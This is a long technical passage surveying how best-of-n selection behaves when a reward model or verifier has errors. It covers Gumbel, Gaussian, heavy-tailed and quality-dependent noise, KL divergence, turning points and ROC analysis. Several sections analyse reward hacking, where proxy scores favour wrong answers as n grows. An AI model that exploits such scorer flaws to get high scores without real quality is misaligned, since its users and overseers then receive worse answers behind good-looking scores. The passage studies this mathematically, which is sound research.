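A scorer with fixed errors favours the answers it overrates, and does so more strongly as n grows. For long free-form answers, the KL divergence stays close to the standard formula and keeps growing with log n. At n = 16,384 and b = s/2, it is about 8.7 nats, compared with about 2 for redrawn noise, though the gain in quality is the same in both cases. A plot of quality against KL divergence for such a scorer therefore flattens as the divergence keeps rising.

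Best-of-n with a fixed scorer can also be written as an exponential tilt, but *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) applies the tilt to the logarithm of an answer's quantile by score, not to the score. The winner's quantile u has density n·exp((n−1) log u), so the tilt has strength n − 1, which increases with every extra sample. With redrawn Gumbel noise, the strength stays at 1/b.

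Ties can also limit the divergence with a fixed scorer. If several answers share the highest score, best-of-n ends up choosing among them at random, and the divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one over their combined probability.

### Why people assume Gumbel noise

One reason comes from the theory of choice, where the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B should not depend on what other options are available. The softmax has this property, since the ratio is exp((f_A − f_B)/b) whatever else is in the pool. John Yellott showed in 1977 that if each option's value gets an independent error of the same shape, only Gumbel errors satisfy Luce's rule for choices among three or more options.

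For two options, the softmax becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f_A − f_B)/b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models on pairwise preferences. They fit the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable under this formula. Labellers would choose with exactly these probabilities if they made a random Gumbel error in judging each answer.

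Gumbel noise is also easy to work with. With normal errors, by contrast, the probability that a particular option wins has no closed form, because computing it requires integrating over the maximum of all the other scores (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024).

Convenience of this kind influences the choice of model. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from human selections, assumes Gumbel errors when annotators pick the highest-scoring item from a list, so that the choices follow a softmax. When annotators pick the lowest-scoring item, it assumes a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with its long tail pointing down. The paper reports an empirical check of these assumptions, but it is hard to see why the distribution of a person's errors would flip with the wording of the question.

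*Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) makes a similar assumption about a tool that ranks job candidates. In its model, the tool adds Gumbel noise to each candidate's true value and sorts the results. The paper defines a more accurate tool as one whose noise has a smaller standard deviation.

None of this shows that a trained reward model has Gumbel errors. The noise in the Bradley–Terry model is in people's comparisons of the answers, and training can average it out. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a reward model could learn the true qualities up to scale and an added constant, even from very inconsistent labellers. It would then rank answers without error, and its gain would have no ceiling below a perfect scorer's.

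A trained reward model's errors can have any distribution, so putting the labellers' b into μ + s²/b does not give the ceiling for best-of-n with that model.

### Adding Gumbel noise on purpose

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a selection rule that doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. The rule draws n answers, scores them, and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(y_i/λ), where y_i is the answer's score and λ is a temperature the user chooses. As λ approaches 0, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches picking one of the n answers uniformly at random.

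By the Gumbel-max trick, soft best-of-n is the same as adding a fresh Gumbel error of scale λ to each score and returning the answer with the highest noisy score. For a fixed λ, the distribution of returned answers approaches the base distribution tilted by exp(y/λ) as n grows. Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They target this tilt because it gives the highest average score for a given divergence from the base model. Ordinary best-of-n can only be adjusted through n, and it can fall well short of the best trade-off between score and divergence.

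*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) adds exponentially distributed noise instead of Gumbel noise, which leads to the same tilt but converges to it faster. In the paper's example, a model has three outputs with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At λ = 0.5 and n = 10, the divergence between the target tilt and the actual distribution is 0.0062 nats with Gumbel noise and 0.0004 with exponential noise.

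Both methods select for the proxy score, which has errors of its own. If those errors are fixed, Gaussian and independent of quality, the weight exp(y/λ) factors into exp(f/λ) exp(ε/λ), so the limit for true quality is μ + s²/λ for any σ. These errors still raise the limiting divergence from s²/(2λ²) to (s² + σ²)/(2λ²) and increase the number of samples needed to get near the limit.

In this Gaussian case, the added noise always lowers the expected quality at a given n, because the top scorer is the best guess. Adding noise is easier to justify when the highest scores can't be trusted.

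## Other error shapes: the tail decides what large n delivers

More samples always help when the scorer's errors are Gaussian, gradually stop helping when they are Gumbel, and eventually do harm under some other error distributions. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare, because a large pool nearly always contains a few of them.

### What holds for any scorer

Some of the theory needs no noise model at all. It starts from the integral V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, which averages the calibration curve Q with weights that move towards the top scores as n grows. Gui and colleagues use it to work out what one more sample is worth:

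V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new answer changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. For any quantile u, the current winner of n answers lies below u with probability u^n, and the new answer lies above u with probability 1 − u. When both happen, the change in the result includes the curve's change in quality at u. The product of the two probabilities is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of a 65th sample depends mainly on how quality changes around the 98.5th percentile.

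Since these weights are never negative, V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, each extra sample gives the falling part more weight relative to the rising part, so once another sample stops helping, no later one will help.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had earlier described four possible curves for true quality: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. Their theorem that no other shape can occur, for any bounded measure of quality, is too strong. Suppose quality averages 0 for the bottom 30% of scores, 0.8 between the 30th and 80th percentiles, 0.1 between the 80th and 99th, and 0.6 above the 99th. V(n) then rises from 0.43 at n = 1 to 0.49 at n = 2, falls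 to 0.20 at n = 20, and climbs towards 0.6 as n grows further. Curves with several turns can easily arise in practice, because averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce them even if each prompt's own curve has one peak.

### Three kinds of tail

The shape of Q depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that errors are independent of quality and that quality is bounded, and let p(x) be the probability density of an error of size x. An answer of quality f that scores y has an error of y − f. By Bayes' rule, the share of answers of quality f among those scoring y is proportional to their share in the base distribution times p(y − f).

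The outcome at high scores therefore depends on how much likelier a large error is than a slightly larger one, which is measured by the slope of −log p(x). If this slope approaches a value β as x grows, then p(y − f) is proportional to exp(βf) at very high scores, and the answers there follow the base distribution tilted by exp(βf). Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) approaches the average quality under this tilted distribution as n grows.

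| Error | Slope of −log p(x) at large x | Limit β | V(n) approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x/σ² | ∞ | The best attainable quality |
| Laplace or logistic, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | A plateau |
| Gumbel, scale b | (1 − e^(−x/b))/b | 1/b | The same plateau |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | About (ν + 1)/x | 0 | μ |
| Pareto, with tail x^(−ν) | (ν + 1)/x | 0 | μ |
| Log-normal | About (log x)/x, times a constant | 0 | μ |

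Student-t errors look like Gaussian errors near the centre but take extreme values more often, especially when ν is small. For large n, best-of-n with Student-t errors is no better than picking an answer at random, as with Pareto and log-normal errors.

A very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or both, and the most likely explanation depends on how probable each combination of quality and error is. Suppose half of a model's answers are right (quality 1), half are wrong (quality 0), and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 6 is either a right answer with an error of 5 or a wrong one with an error of 6. With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so the answer is almost certainly right. With Student-t errors and ν = 3, an error of 5 is only about twice as likely as an error of 6.

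The odds that an answer is right, at several scores, are as follows.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 245 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | About 300 million | 4.1 | 1.2 |

With Student-t errors, an answer that scores 2 is much more likely to be correct than one that scores 20, but best-of-n always ranks the 20 higher. Putting the probability that an answer is correct at each score into the integral for V(n) gives the success rate of best-of-n.

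| Error | n = 1 | n = 11 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 50% | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Laplace | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 50% | 84% | 64% | 53% | 50% |

At n = 11, the Gaussian and Student-t scorers do equally well. Testing only pools of that size would not reveal that one of them gets worse as n increases.

Gui and colleagues also show that if the slope of −log p(x) never decreases as x grows, independent errors cannot make Q fall, whatever the distribution of quality. Gaussian, Laplace, logistic and Gumbel errors all satisfy this condition. For any error distribution that doesn't, Q falls somewhere for some mix of two quality levels.

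The three regimes also differ in how fast they approach their limits. When the tail is exactly exponential beyond some point, the distance to the plateau shrinks at least geometrically with n. Gaussian errors give the best limit, but convergence to it is very slow. If quality is spread evenly up to its maximum, the remaining gap is about σ/√(2 log n) for large n, so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. With Student-t errors, the remaining gain over μ eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), which is fast when ν is small.

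The same pattern appears when a selector keeps a fixed top share of candidates instead of the best of n. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that as the share shrinks, average quality levels off with exponential errors, rises steadily with normal errors, and rises then falls with power-law errors. They also warn that when score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. That threshold looks far too strict, because their derivation uses errors twelve times as large, relative to the spread of quality, as the correlation implies.

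### Selecting by a threshold

The results so far assume that quality has a maximum. If it doesn't, the tail of the quality distribution matters too, because an extreme score could come from an extremely good answer.

Suppose quality and error are both standard normal and add up to a score of 8. Up to a constant, the negative log probability of a normal value x is x²/2. The total is 32 if quality or error supplies all 8 points, but only 16 if each supplies 4. An even split is therefore the most likely explanation, so high scores go with high quality.

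Now suppose that the densities of quality and error both fall off like exp(−√x) and the score is 100. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−10) if one of them supplies the whole 100, and to exp(−14.1) if each supplies 50. The score therefore almost certainly comes from one extreme value, and if errors have even slightly heavier tails than quality, that value is usually the error.

Statisticians knew of this effect before anyone applied it to reward models. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) cites a 2012 review by O'Hagan and Pericchi of Bayesian models with heavy tails. When the noise has fatter tails than the signal, such models discount an extreme reading as an outlier. When both have heavy tails, the posterior distribution can have two peaks, one where the signal is extreme and one where the noise is.

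*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about the average quality of answers that score above a threshold t, again with independent errors. The first assumes that the errors are subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two of them is very large, one accounts for nearly all of it. If quality's tail is also lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, the average quality of answers above the threshold returns to μ as t rises. The second assumes that the error's tail falls off so fast that P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) goes to zero. If quality has no upper limit, its average above the threshold then grows without limit.

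Gumbel errors have a tail too light for the first theorem and too heavy for the second, because the ratio in the second approaches e^(−1/b) instead of zero. This fits the finite ceiling on the gain from selection when errors are Gumbel and quality is normal.

A threshold rule draws answers until one's score reaches the threshold, however long that takes, while best-of-n stops after n draws and returns the top scorer, even if it's mediocre. The two rules can give different average quality for the same amount of sampling. The theorems also don't establish how large n must be before a limit matters.

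The limits still carry over, because best-of-n is equivalent to picking a random answer from a top share of random size, and that share shrinks towards zero as n grows. If quality has a finite mean, V(n) approaches the same limit as the average above a rising threshold.

The same equivalence gives a lower bound on V(n). The condition f + ε > t is the same as f > t − ε, and for any given error, imposing it cannot lower the average of f. Every top share therefore has an average f at least as high as that of the base distribution, and so does the best of n. Even if independent errors have heavy enough tails to remove all the benefit of selection, the result is on average no worse than a random pick.

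Most of the paper concerns a different method, which trains a model to get high scores while penalising its KL divergence from the base model. Heavy tails can make that penalty nearly useless. Suppose that scores average about zero and one output in a million scores above 1,000. A model that returns such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence, and that its true quality may be no better than the base model's.

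Best-of-n doesn't produce models of this kind, because n largely determines its divergence when the answers are long and the scorer is fixed. According to the paper, a bounded reward prevents this failure in training. But squeezing a scorer's output into a bounded range doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still returns the same answers.

### Which simulated scorers got worse

Gui and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated scorers. They combined three distributions of quality (uniform, normal, and an even mix of right and wrong), six correlations between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 pools of 512 answers and tracked average quality up to n = 512. They counted quality as falling only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 was entirely above zero.

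With uniform quality, none of the Gaussian or Laplace scorers got worse as n grew. Most of the Laplace curves had a small peak before n = 512, which was sampling error around the plateau, since the theory rules out a real peak. With Student-t errors, quality clearly fell at all six correlations for 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. It did not clearly fall for 10 degrees of freedom, and for 30 it was still rising at n = 512.

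In theory, the scorer with 30 degrees of freedom also returns to μ eventually, but its tail is so close to Gaussian that the return is extremely slow. At n = 512, the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

A rule of thumb from the same paper indicates how slow. The slope of −log p(x) for a Student-t error rises until x reaches √ν times the error's scale, then falls. More samples should start to hurt when a typical pool contains an error of that size, at n of about 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student-t variable.

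| Degrees of freedom ν | Best n by the rule | Uniform quality, up to n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | Fell at all six correlations |
| 4 | 17 | Fell at all six correlations |
| 6 | 40 | Fell at all six correlations |
| 10 | About 200 | No clear fall |
| 30 | About 330,000 | Still rising |

Gui and colleagues checked the rule on an even mix of right and wrong answers with fairly noisy scorers. For ν = 1, 3 and 5, the rule predicted a best n of 4, 11 and 26, while the exact values were 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

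The rule assumes that quality varies little compared with the noise, so it predicts too early a peak for accurate scorers. With ν = 2.5, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by n = 512 shrank from 0.50s to 0.30s. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was under 0.02s. A more accurate scorer of the same type makes the drop later and smaller but doesn't prevent it.

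The distribution of quality also mattered. When answers were either right or wrong, 28 of the 54 scorers got worse by n = 512, compared with 24 for uniform quality and 17 for normal quality. With normal quality, a larger pool keeps producing better answers, and these can outscore answers with extreme errors.

Even a few badly scored answers can change the limit. Suppose a scorer's errors are Gaussian except on one answer in 10,000, where they follow a Student-t distribution. The most extreme scores then come almost entirely from these exceptions, so V(n) eventually returns to μ. At n = 64, however, only about 0.6% of pools contain an exception, so the success rate can differ from a purely Gaussian scorer's by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

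So no measured curve can rule out a fall at larger n. We can learn almost nothing about the top 0.01% of scores from a test up to n = 64 or from the scorer's overall correlation with quality.

The limits are idealisations. Kwa and colleagues point out that a language model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many outputs, so its errors can't literally have a heavy tail. They treat an error as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. The predictions for large n then apply only while the pool stays within that range.

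### Averaging repeated scores changes the tail

With redrawn Gumbel errors, averaging k scorings multiplies the limiting β by k, although it divides the standard deviation by only √k. The calculations below show why and extend the result to other error distributions. They are short derivations from the results above, not published findings.

Far into the right tail, the density of a Gumbel error is close to e^(−x/b)/b. The sum of k such errors has a density proportional to x^(k−1) e^(−x/b), because a large total x is equally improbable however the errors divide it, and the number of ways to divide it grows like x^(k−1). Dividing the sum by k gives the average a density proportional to

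x^(k−1) e^(−kx/b).

The slope of −log p(x) is then k/b − (k−1)/x, which approaches k/b.

In the earlier example with 20% right answers and b = 0.5, the ceiling on the success rate was 65%. Averaging two scorings raises it to 93%, and averaging four raises it to 99.9%. A scorer with half the Gumbel noise has the same standard deviation as the average of four scorings, but its ceiling is only 93%.

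Reaching the higher ceiling takes a large pool. At n = 16, even a perfect scorer would return a right answer only 97% of the time. For small pools, the standard deviation of the averaged error is a better guide than its tail, especially because the term (k−1)/x shrinks slowly as x grows.

When a scorer has Student-t errors, averaging k scorings delays V(n)'s return to μ but doesn't prevent it, because the limiting slope is still zero. The average error is very large mainly when one of the k errors is k times that size, so averaging makes large errors rarer by a factor of k^(ν−1). For four scorings and ν = 3, that factor is 16.

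Taking the median of three scorings would help more. The median is extreme only if at least two of the scorings are, so its tail falls off like x^(−2ν) instead of x^(−ν). If each scoring's error has ν = 3, the median's error has the same kind of tail as a single error with ν = 6. For Gumbel errors, taking the median of three doubles the limiting β, while averaging triples it, so the better way to combine scores depends on the tail.

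### If errors depend on the answer

Most of this theory assumes that a scorer's errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems not to hold in practice. A reward model overrates an answer because of something in it, such as its length or a confident tone, and answers with that feature may be systematically better or worse than the rest.

Light-tailed errors guarantee much less when they depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal. The scorer makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and no errors on any others. If it made errors with that variance on every answer, selecting on ever higher scores would raise quality without limit. The scorer in the example is more accurate, yet the average quality of its highest-scoring answers returns to the mean, μ, because a very high score is more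 likely to come from a large error on a middling answer than from an exceptional answer. When errors vary most among the worst answers, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, true quality fell under strong selection. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality shouldn't cause such a fall, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors may not have been independent, because the features that earn an undeserved high score may also make an answer worse. They allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

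The theory of independent errors still helps tell these explanations apart. Heavy-tailed independent errors can make quality fall from a peak, but no independent errors can bring it below μ, the average quality of a randomly chosen answer. So if a measured curve drops below μ by more than sampling error, the scorer's errors must be related to quality.

The integral for V(n) and the result on turning points don't require independence either. For right-or-wrong answers, Gui and colleagues replace the tail of the error with a ratio that can be measured directly, the density of right answers divided by that of wrong answers at each score. The odds that an answer with a given score is right are the base odds times this ratio. As n grows, the success rate approaches 100% if the ratio increases without limit at the highest scores, and returns to μ if the ratio approaches 1. If wrong answers have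 the longer upper tail, the ratio falls to zero, and best-of-n almost always returns a wrong answer when n is large enough, even if right answers score higher on average.

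## Errors that depend on the output being scored

Suppose half of a model's answers are right (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0), and two scorers make Gaussian errors that average zero. Scorer W's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 on wrong answers and 1 on right answers. For scorer R, the two figures are swapped.

The two scorers match on the usual measures. Both have an average error variance of 1.625 and a correlation of 0.37 with quality, and both rank a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. Their success rates under best-of-n, computed by numerical integration, are as follows.

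| Scorer | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (noisier on wrong answers) | 50% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 50% |
| R (noisier on right answers) | 50% | 61% | 73% | 93% | 99% |

A single noise level can't predict both rows, because it leaves out which answers the large errors fall on.

### Gaussian errors whose spread varies with quality

With equal Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an answer that scores 6 is almost certainly right. With scorer W, a wrong answer needs an error of 6 to get that score, which is only 4 standard deviations, while a right answer needs an error of 5, which is 5 standard deviations. An answer that scores 6 with W is therefore about 60 times as likely to be wrong as right.

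The general argument has the same form. If an answer of quality f has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ(f), the log density of a score y is

−y²/(2σ(f)²) + y·f/σ(f)² − f²/(2σ(f)²) − log σ(f), plus a constant.

When σ is the same for every answer, so is the first term, and the second term favours high quality. When σ varies between quality levels, so does the first term, which grows like y² while the second grows only like y. At high enough scores, the first term therefore outweighs the second and favours the quality level with the largest σ.

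Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) then converges to the quality level with the largest error spread, provided that quality is bounded, σ varies continuously and only one level has the largest spread. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n returns the worst answers when n is large.

They tested this with quality spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, giving it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error's standard deviation changed exponentially with quality and was about 7.4 times as large at one end of the range as at the other. When the best answers had the noisiest scores, average quality was highest at n = 512, the largest n tested, for all six correlations between score and quality. When the worst answers had the noisiest scores, the results were as follows.

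| Correlation of score and quality | Best n | Result at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Quality 1.939 below its peak |
| 0.6 | 6 | Clear fall |
| 0.7 | 12 | Clear fall |
| 0.8 | 32 | Quality 0.600 below its peak |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | None below 512 | No clear fall yet |

No answer has a quality above 1.73, so a drop of 1.939 from the peak leaves average quality below 0, the average for a random choice. Independent errors could not make selection worse than random.

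The scorer with a correlation of 0.8 ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. In the Gaussian model with equal noise, a scorer with that pairwise accuracy keeps about 86% of the possible gain at every n. But the gain from the 0.8 scorer shrank after n = 32, and as n grows without bound, it would select the worst answers.

Noise that varies with quality isn't always harmful. Suppose a scorer multiplies the true quality by 1 + ε, so its errors grow with the distance of quality from zero. If the worst answer is further from zero than the best, V(n) converges to the worst level. If they are equally far from zero, the y² terms are equal, the next term favours the best answers, and more samples help. Gui and colleagues found no fall in V(n) in their simulations of this second case.

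### Right and wrong answers as two competing groups

When answers are either right or wrong, we can describe a scorer by two score distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between right and wrong answers. If a share p of the model's answers is right, a large pool of n answers contains about np right ones and n(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one.

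With two samples, the scorer makes only one comparison. If both answers are right or both are wrong, its choice doesn't affect the result. If only one is right, the scorer picks it with probability P, its pairwise accuracy. Going from one sample to two therefore changes the success rate by p(1−p)(2P−1), where p is the success rate with one sample. This change is positive exactly when P is above one half.

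With many samples, the result depends on how fast each group's highest score grows. For a Gaussian group with mean m and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly m + σ√(2 log n). Only the second term grows with n, so the selected output eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. If the standard deviations are equal, it comes from the group with the higher mean.

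The scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Together, the first step and the limit give four patterns.

| Gaussian condition | From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| μ_c > μ_w, σ_c ≥ σ_w | Rises | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| μ_c < μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | Falls | Recovers and rises towards 100% |
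| μ_c > μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | Rises | Peaks, then falls towards 0% |
| μ_c < μ_w, σ_c ≤ σ_w | Falls | Keeps falling towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking, and scorer W is an example of it. In simulations with Gaussian scores and base rates of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the accuracy curves followed the predicted patterns.

For two groups with Gaussian scores, the log of the ratio between their densities is quadratic in the score, so the calibration curve changes direction at most once, and so does V(n).

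The theory also covers other distributions. By a classical theorem, if the rescaled maximum of many draws converges, it follows one of three distributions, depending on whether the tail is light, heavy or bounded. Yano and colleagues use this to show that, as n grows, the selected output can come almost always from one group or the other, or the success rate can approach a fixed value in between. They expect the last case to be very rare in practice, because two Gaussian groups produce it only if they are identical.

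This outcome is rare for Gaussian scores, but independent Gumbel or Student-t errors always produce it. Heavy tails can also help, because success approaches 100% as n grows if the scores of right answers have a heavier upper tail than those of wrong answers.

Even when the failure rate goes to zero as n grows, it falls far more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect one. A perfect scorer fails with probability (1−p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. For Gaussian scores with r = σ_c/σ_w greater than 1, the failure rate shrinks roughly like n^(−(r²−1)), apart from factors that vary more slowly than any power of n. At r = 1 the exponent is zero and the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' result for independent Gaussian errors.

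### The turning scale

For the pattern that rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate when the wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the turning scale

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 1 apart and the spreads are 1 and 1.25, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.0625) = 8 and n* is about 2,980. Spreads of 1 and 1.5, as for scorer W, give an exponent of 2 and an n* of about 7. With spreads of 1 and 1.1, n* is e^50, which is too many samples for anyone to observe the fall.

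The difference in spreads is squared inside an exponential, so small errors in measuring it change n* a lot. In the first example, where the difference is 0.25, an estimate of 0.20 would put n* at about 270,000, and an estimate of 0.30 at about 260.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the maxima cross, not as the exact best n. But they report that it aligned with the best n in their simulations, and they base a stopping rule on it. Numerical integration at a base rate of 50% shows how far n* can be from the best n.

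| Spreads, right and wrong | n* | Best n | Success at best n | Success falls back to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.25 | 2,980 | About 30 | 74% | At about 47,000 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 7 | About 5 | 65% | At about 64 |

In the first row, n* is about a hundred times the best n, but it still underestimates the n at which the wrong answers catch up with the right ones. At n* = 2,980, the success rate is still 63%.

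The crossing comes later than n* because √(2 log n) overstates the typical maximum of n normal draws. At n = 2,980 the formula gives 4, but only about one draw in 31,600 lies more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. The typical maxima of the two groups therefore meet when each group has roughly 31,600 answers.

Success peaks much earlier than the crossing because an extra sample starts to do harm as soon as the scores it adds are worse evidence than the scores it replaces. The odds that an answer is right are highest at a score of

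(μ_c σ_w² − μ_w σ_c²)/(σ_w² − σ_c²),

and they fall on either side. With μ_w = 0, this score is 2.78 in the first row and 1.8 in the second, or about the 97.5th and 84th percentiles of all scores. The value of one more sample depends mainly on the calibration curve near the percentile n/(n+1), which suggests a best n of about 38 and 5. Those values are much closer to the computed peaks than n* is in the first row.

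### The lower-left corner of the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes the same contest without assuming any distribution. For a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that score above it, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that do. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. It starts in the lower-left corner, where the threshold is so high that no answer passes, and ends in the upper-right corner, where every answer does.

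The area under the curve equals the scorer's pairwise accuracy, which is 0.71 for both W and R. The curves themselves are very different.

| False-positive rate | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, scorer W | 84% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| True-positive rate, scorer R | 75% | 43% | 19% | 8% |

Scorer W is better at lenient thresholds and much worse at strict ones. Below a false-positive rate of about 2.3%, its curve lies under the diagonal, so wrong answers pass the threshold more often than right ones.

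Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but the highest of n scores usually lies in about the top 1/n of all scores. The share of answers above a threshold is p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR, so a small share means that both rates are small. Adding up the ways in which a right answer can win gives

V(n) = np ∫ (1 − p·TPR − (1−p)·FPR)^(n−1) dTPR,

where the integral runs along the ROC curve from the lower-left corner. The factor raised to the power n−1 is nearly zero except close to that corner. At n = 64 and p = 0.5, half of the winners come from the part of the curve where the two rates average less than 1.1%. The rest of the curve determines most of the area but has little influence on which answer wins.

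The slope of the curve at a threshold equals the density of right answers at that score divided by the density of wrong answers, so the slope at the corner determines the success rate for large n. That slope is zero for scorer W and infinite for scorer R.

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners, joined to them by straight lines. In a large pool, best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers, so the odds of success are the base odds times TPR/FPR. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related procedure, which draws answers one at a time until the verifier accepts one.

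Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, work out how that procedure falls short of always returning a right answer. If nothing restricts how far the output may move from the base model's distribution, the shortfall is

(1−p)(1 − pJ/a),

where a = p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR is the share of answers accepted and J = TPR − FPR is Youden's index, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy. The procedure needs 1/a draws on average.

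Mukherjee and colleagues write that a smaller J means a larger shortfall. That is true if a stays the same, but a stricter verifier also accepts fewer answers. We can compare two verifiers at p = 20%.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Average draws | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.8 | 69% |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 0.49 | 9.3 | 93% |

The strict verifier rejects half the right answers and has a much lower J, but its success rate is far higher because it is 50 times as likely to accept a given right answer as a given wrong one. If samples take little compute, missing a right answer matters less than accepting a wrong one.

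A theorem in *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that check answers with tools, suggests the same conclusion. If a model gives the right answer half the time and a verifier does better than chance on both right and wrong answers, then rejecting wrong answers more reliably raises the success rate of best-of-n for every n of 2 or more.

### Unequal noise that the selector knows

So far the noise has depended on quality, which isn't available to the selector. Sometimes, though, the selector has information about which scores are less reliable. For example, the scorer may have evaluated some answers once and others many times, or an ensemble of scorers may disagree more about some answers than others.

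*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with n boxes. Each box holds a hidden reward drawn from the same unknown distribution. The selector sees each reward plus a Gaussian error, whose standard deviation is known and differs from box to box. In best-of-n, the boxes are answers and the rewards are their true qualities.

When errors depend on the output, taking the top score can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. The proof uses a pool of n outputs in which a number proportional to log n have very large errors and the rest have none. One of the noisy outputs almost always has the top score, and its reward is close to that of a randomly chosen output. Taking the top score among the other outputs would give nearly the best reward in the whole pool.

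A few very noisy scores can remove most of the gain from selection. Suppose 100 answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation s. The scorer scores 95 of them perfectly, but its errors on the other 5 have a standard deviation of 10s. One of those 5 is selected about 92% of the time. The expected gain in quality is about 0.3s, compared with about 2.5s when selecting from only the 95 accurately scored answers.

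Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that subtracting a penalty proportional to each score's noise can fail as badly as using no penalty. Bax and colleagues had proposed such a penalty in 2012 for choosing advertisements. A small penalty doesn't remove the noisiest candidates, while a large one also pushes down good candidates with modest noise. The proof combines both problems in one pool, where no penalty size works.

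One selection rule picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the outputs with the least noise in their scores, and selects the highest-scoring output among them. It requires ranking the outputs by noise level, but not knowing the levels themselves. If a share c of the outputs has low enough noise, the rule's expected reward is at least c²/20 times the expected highest reward in the pool. At c = 0.5 this bound is 1/80, which is weak in practice, but for a fixed c it doesn't shrink as n grows.

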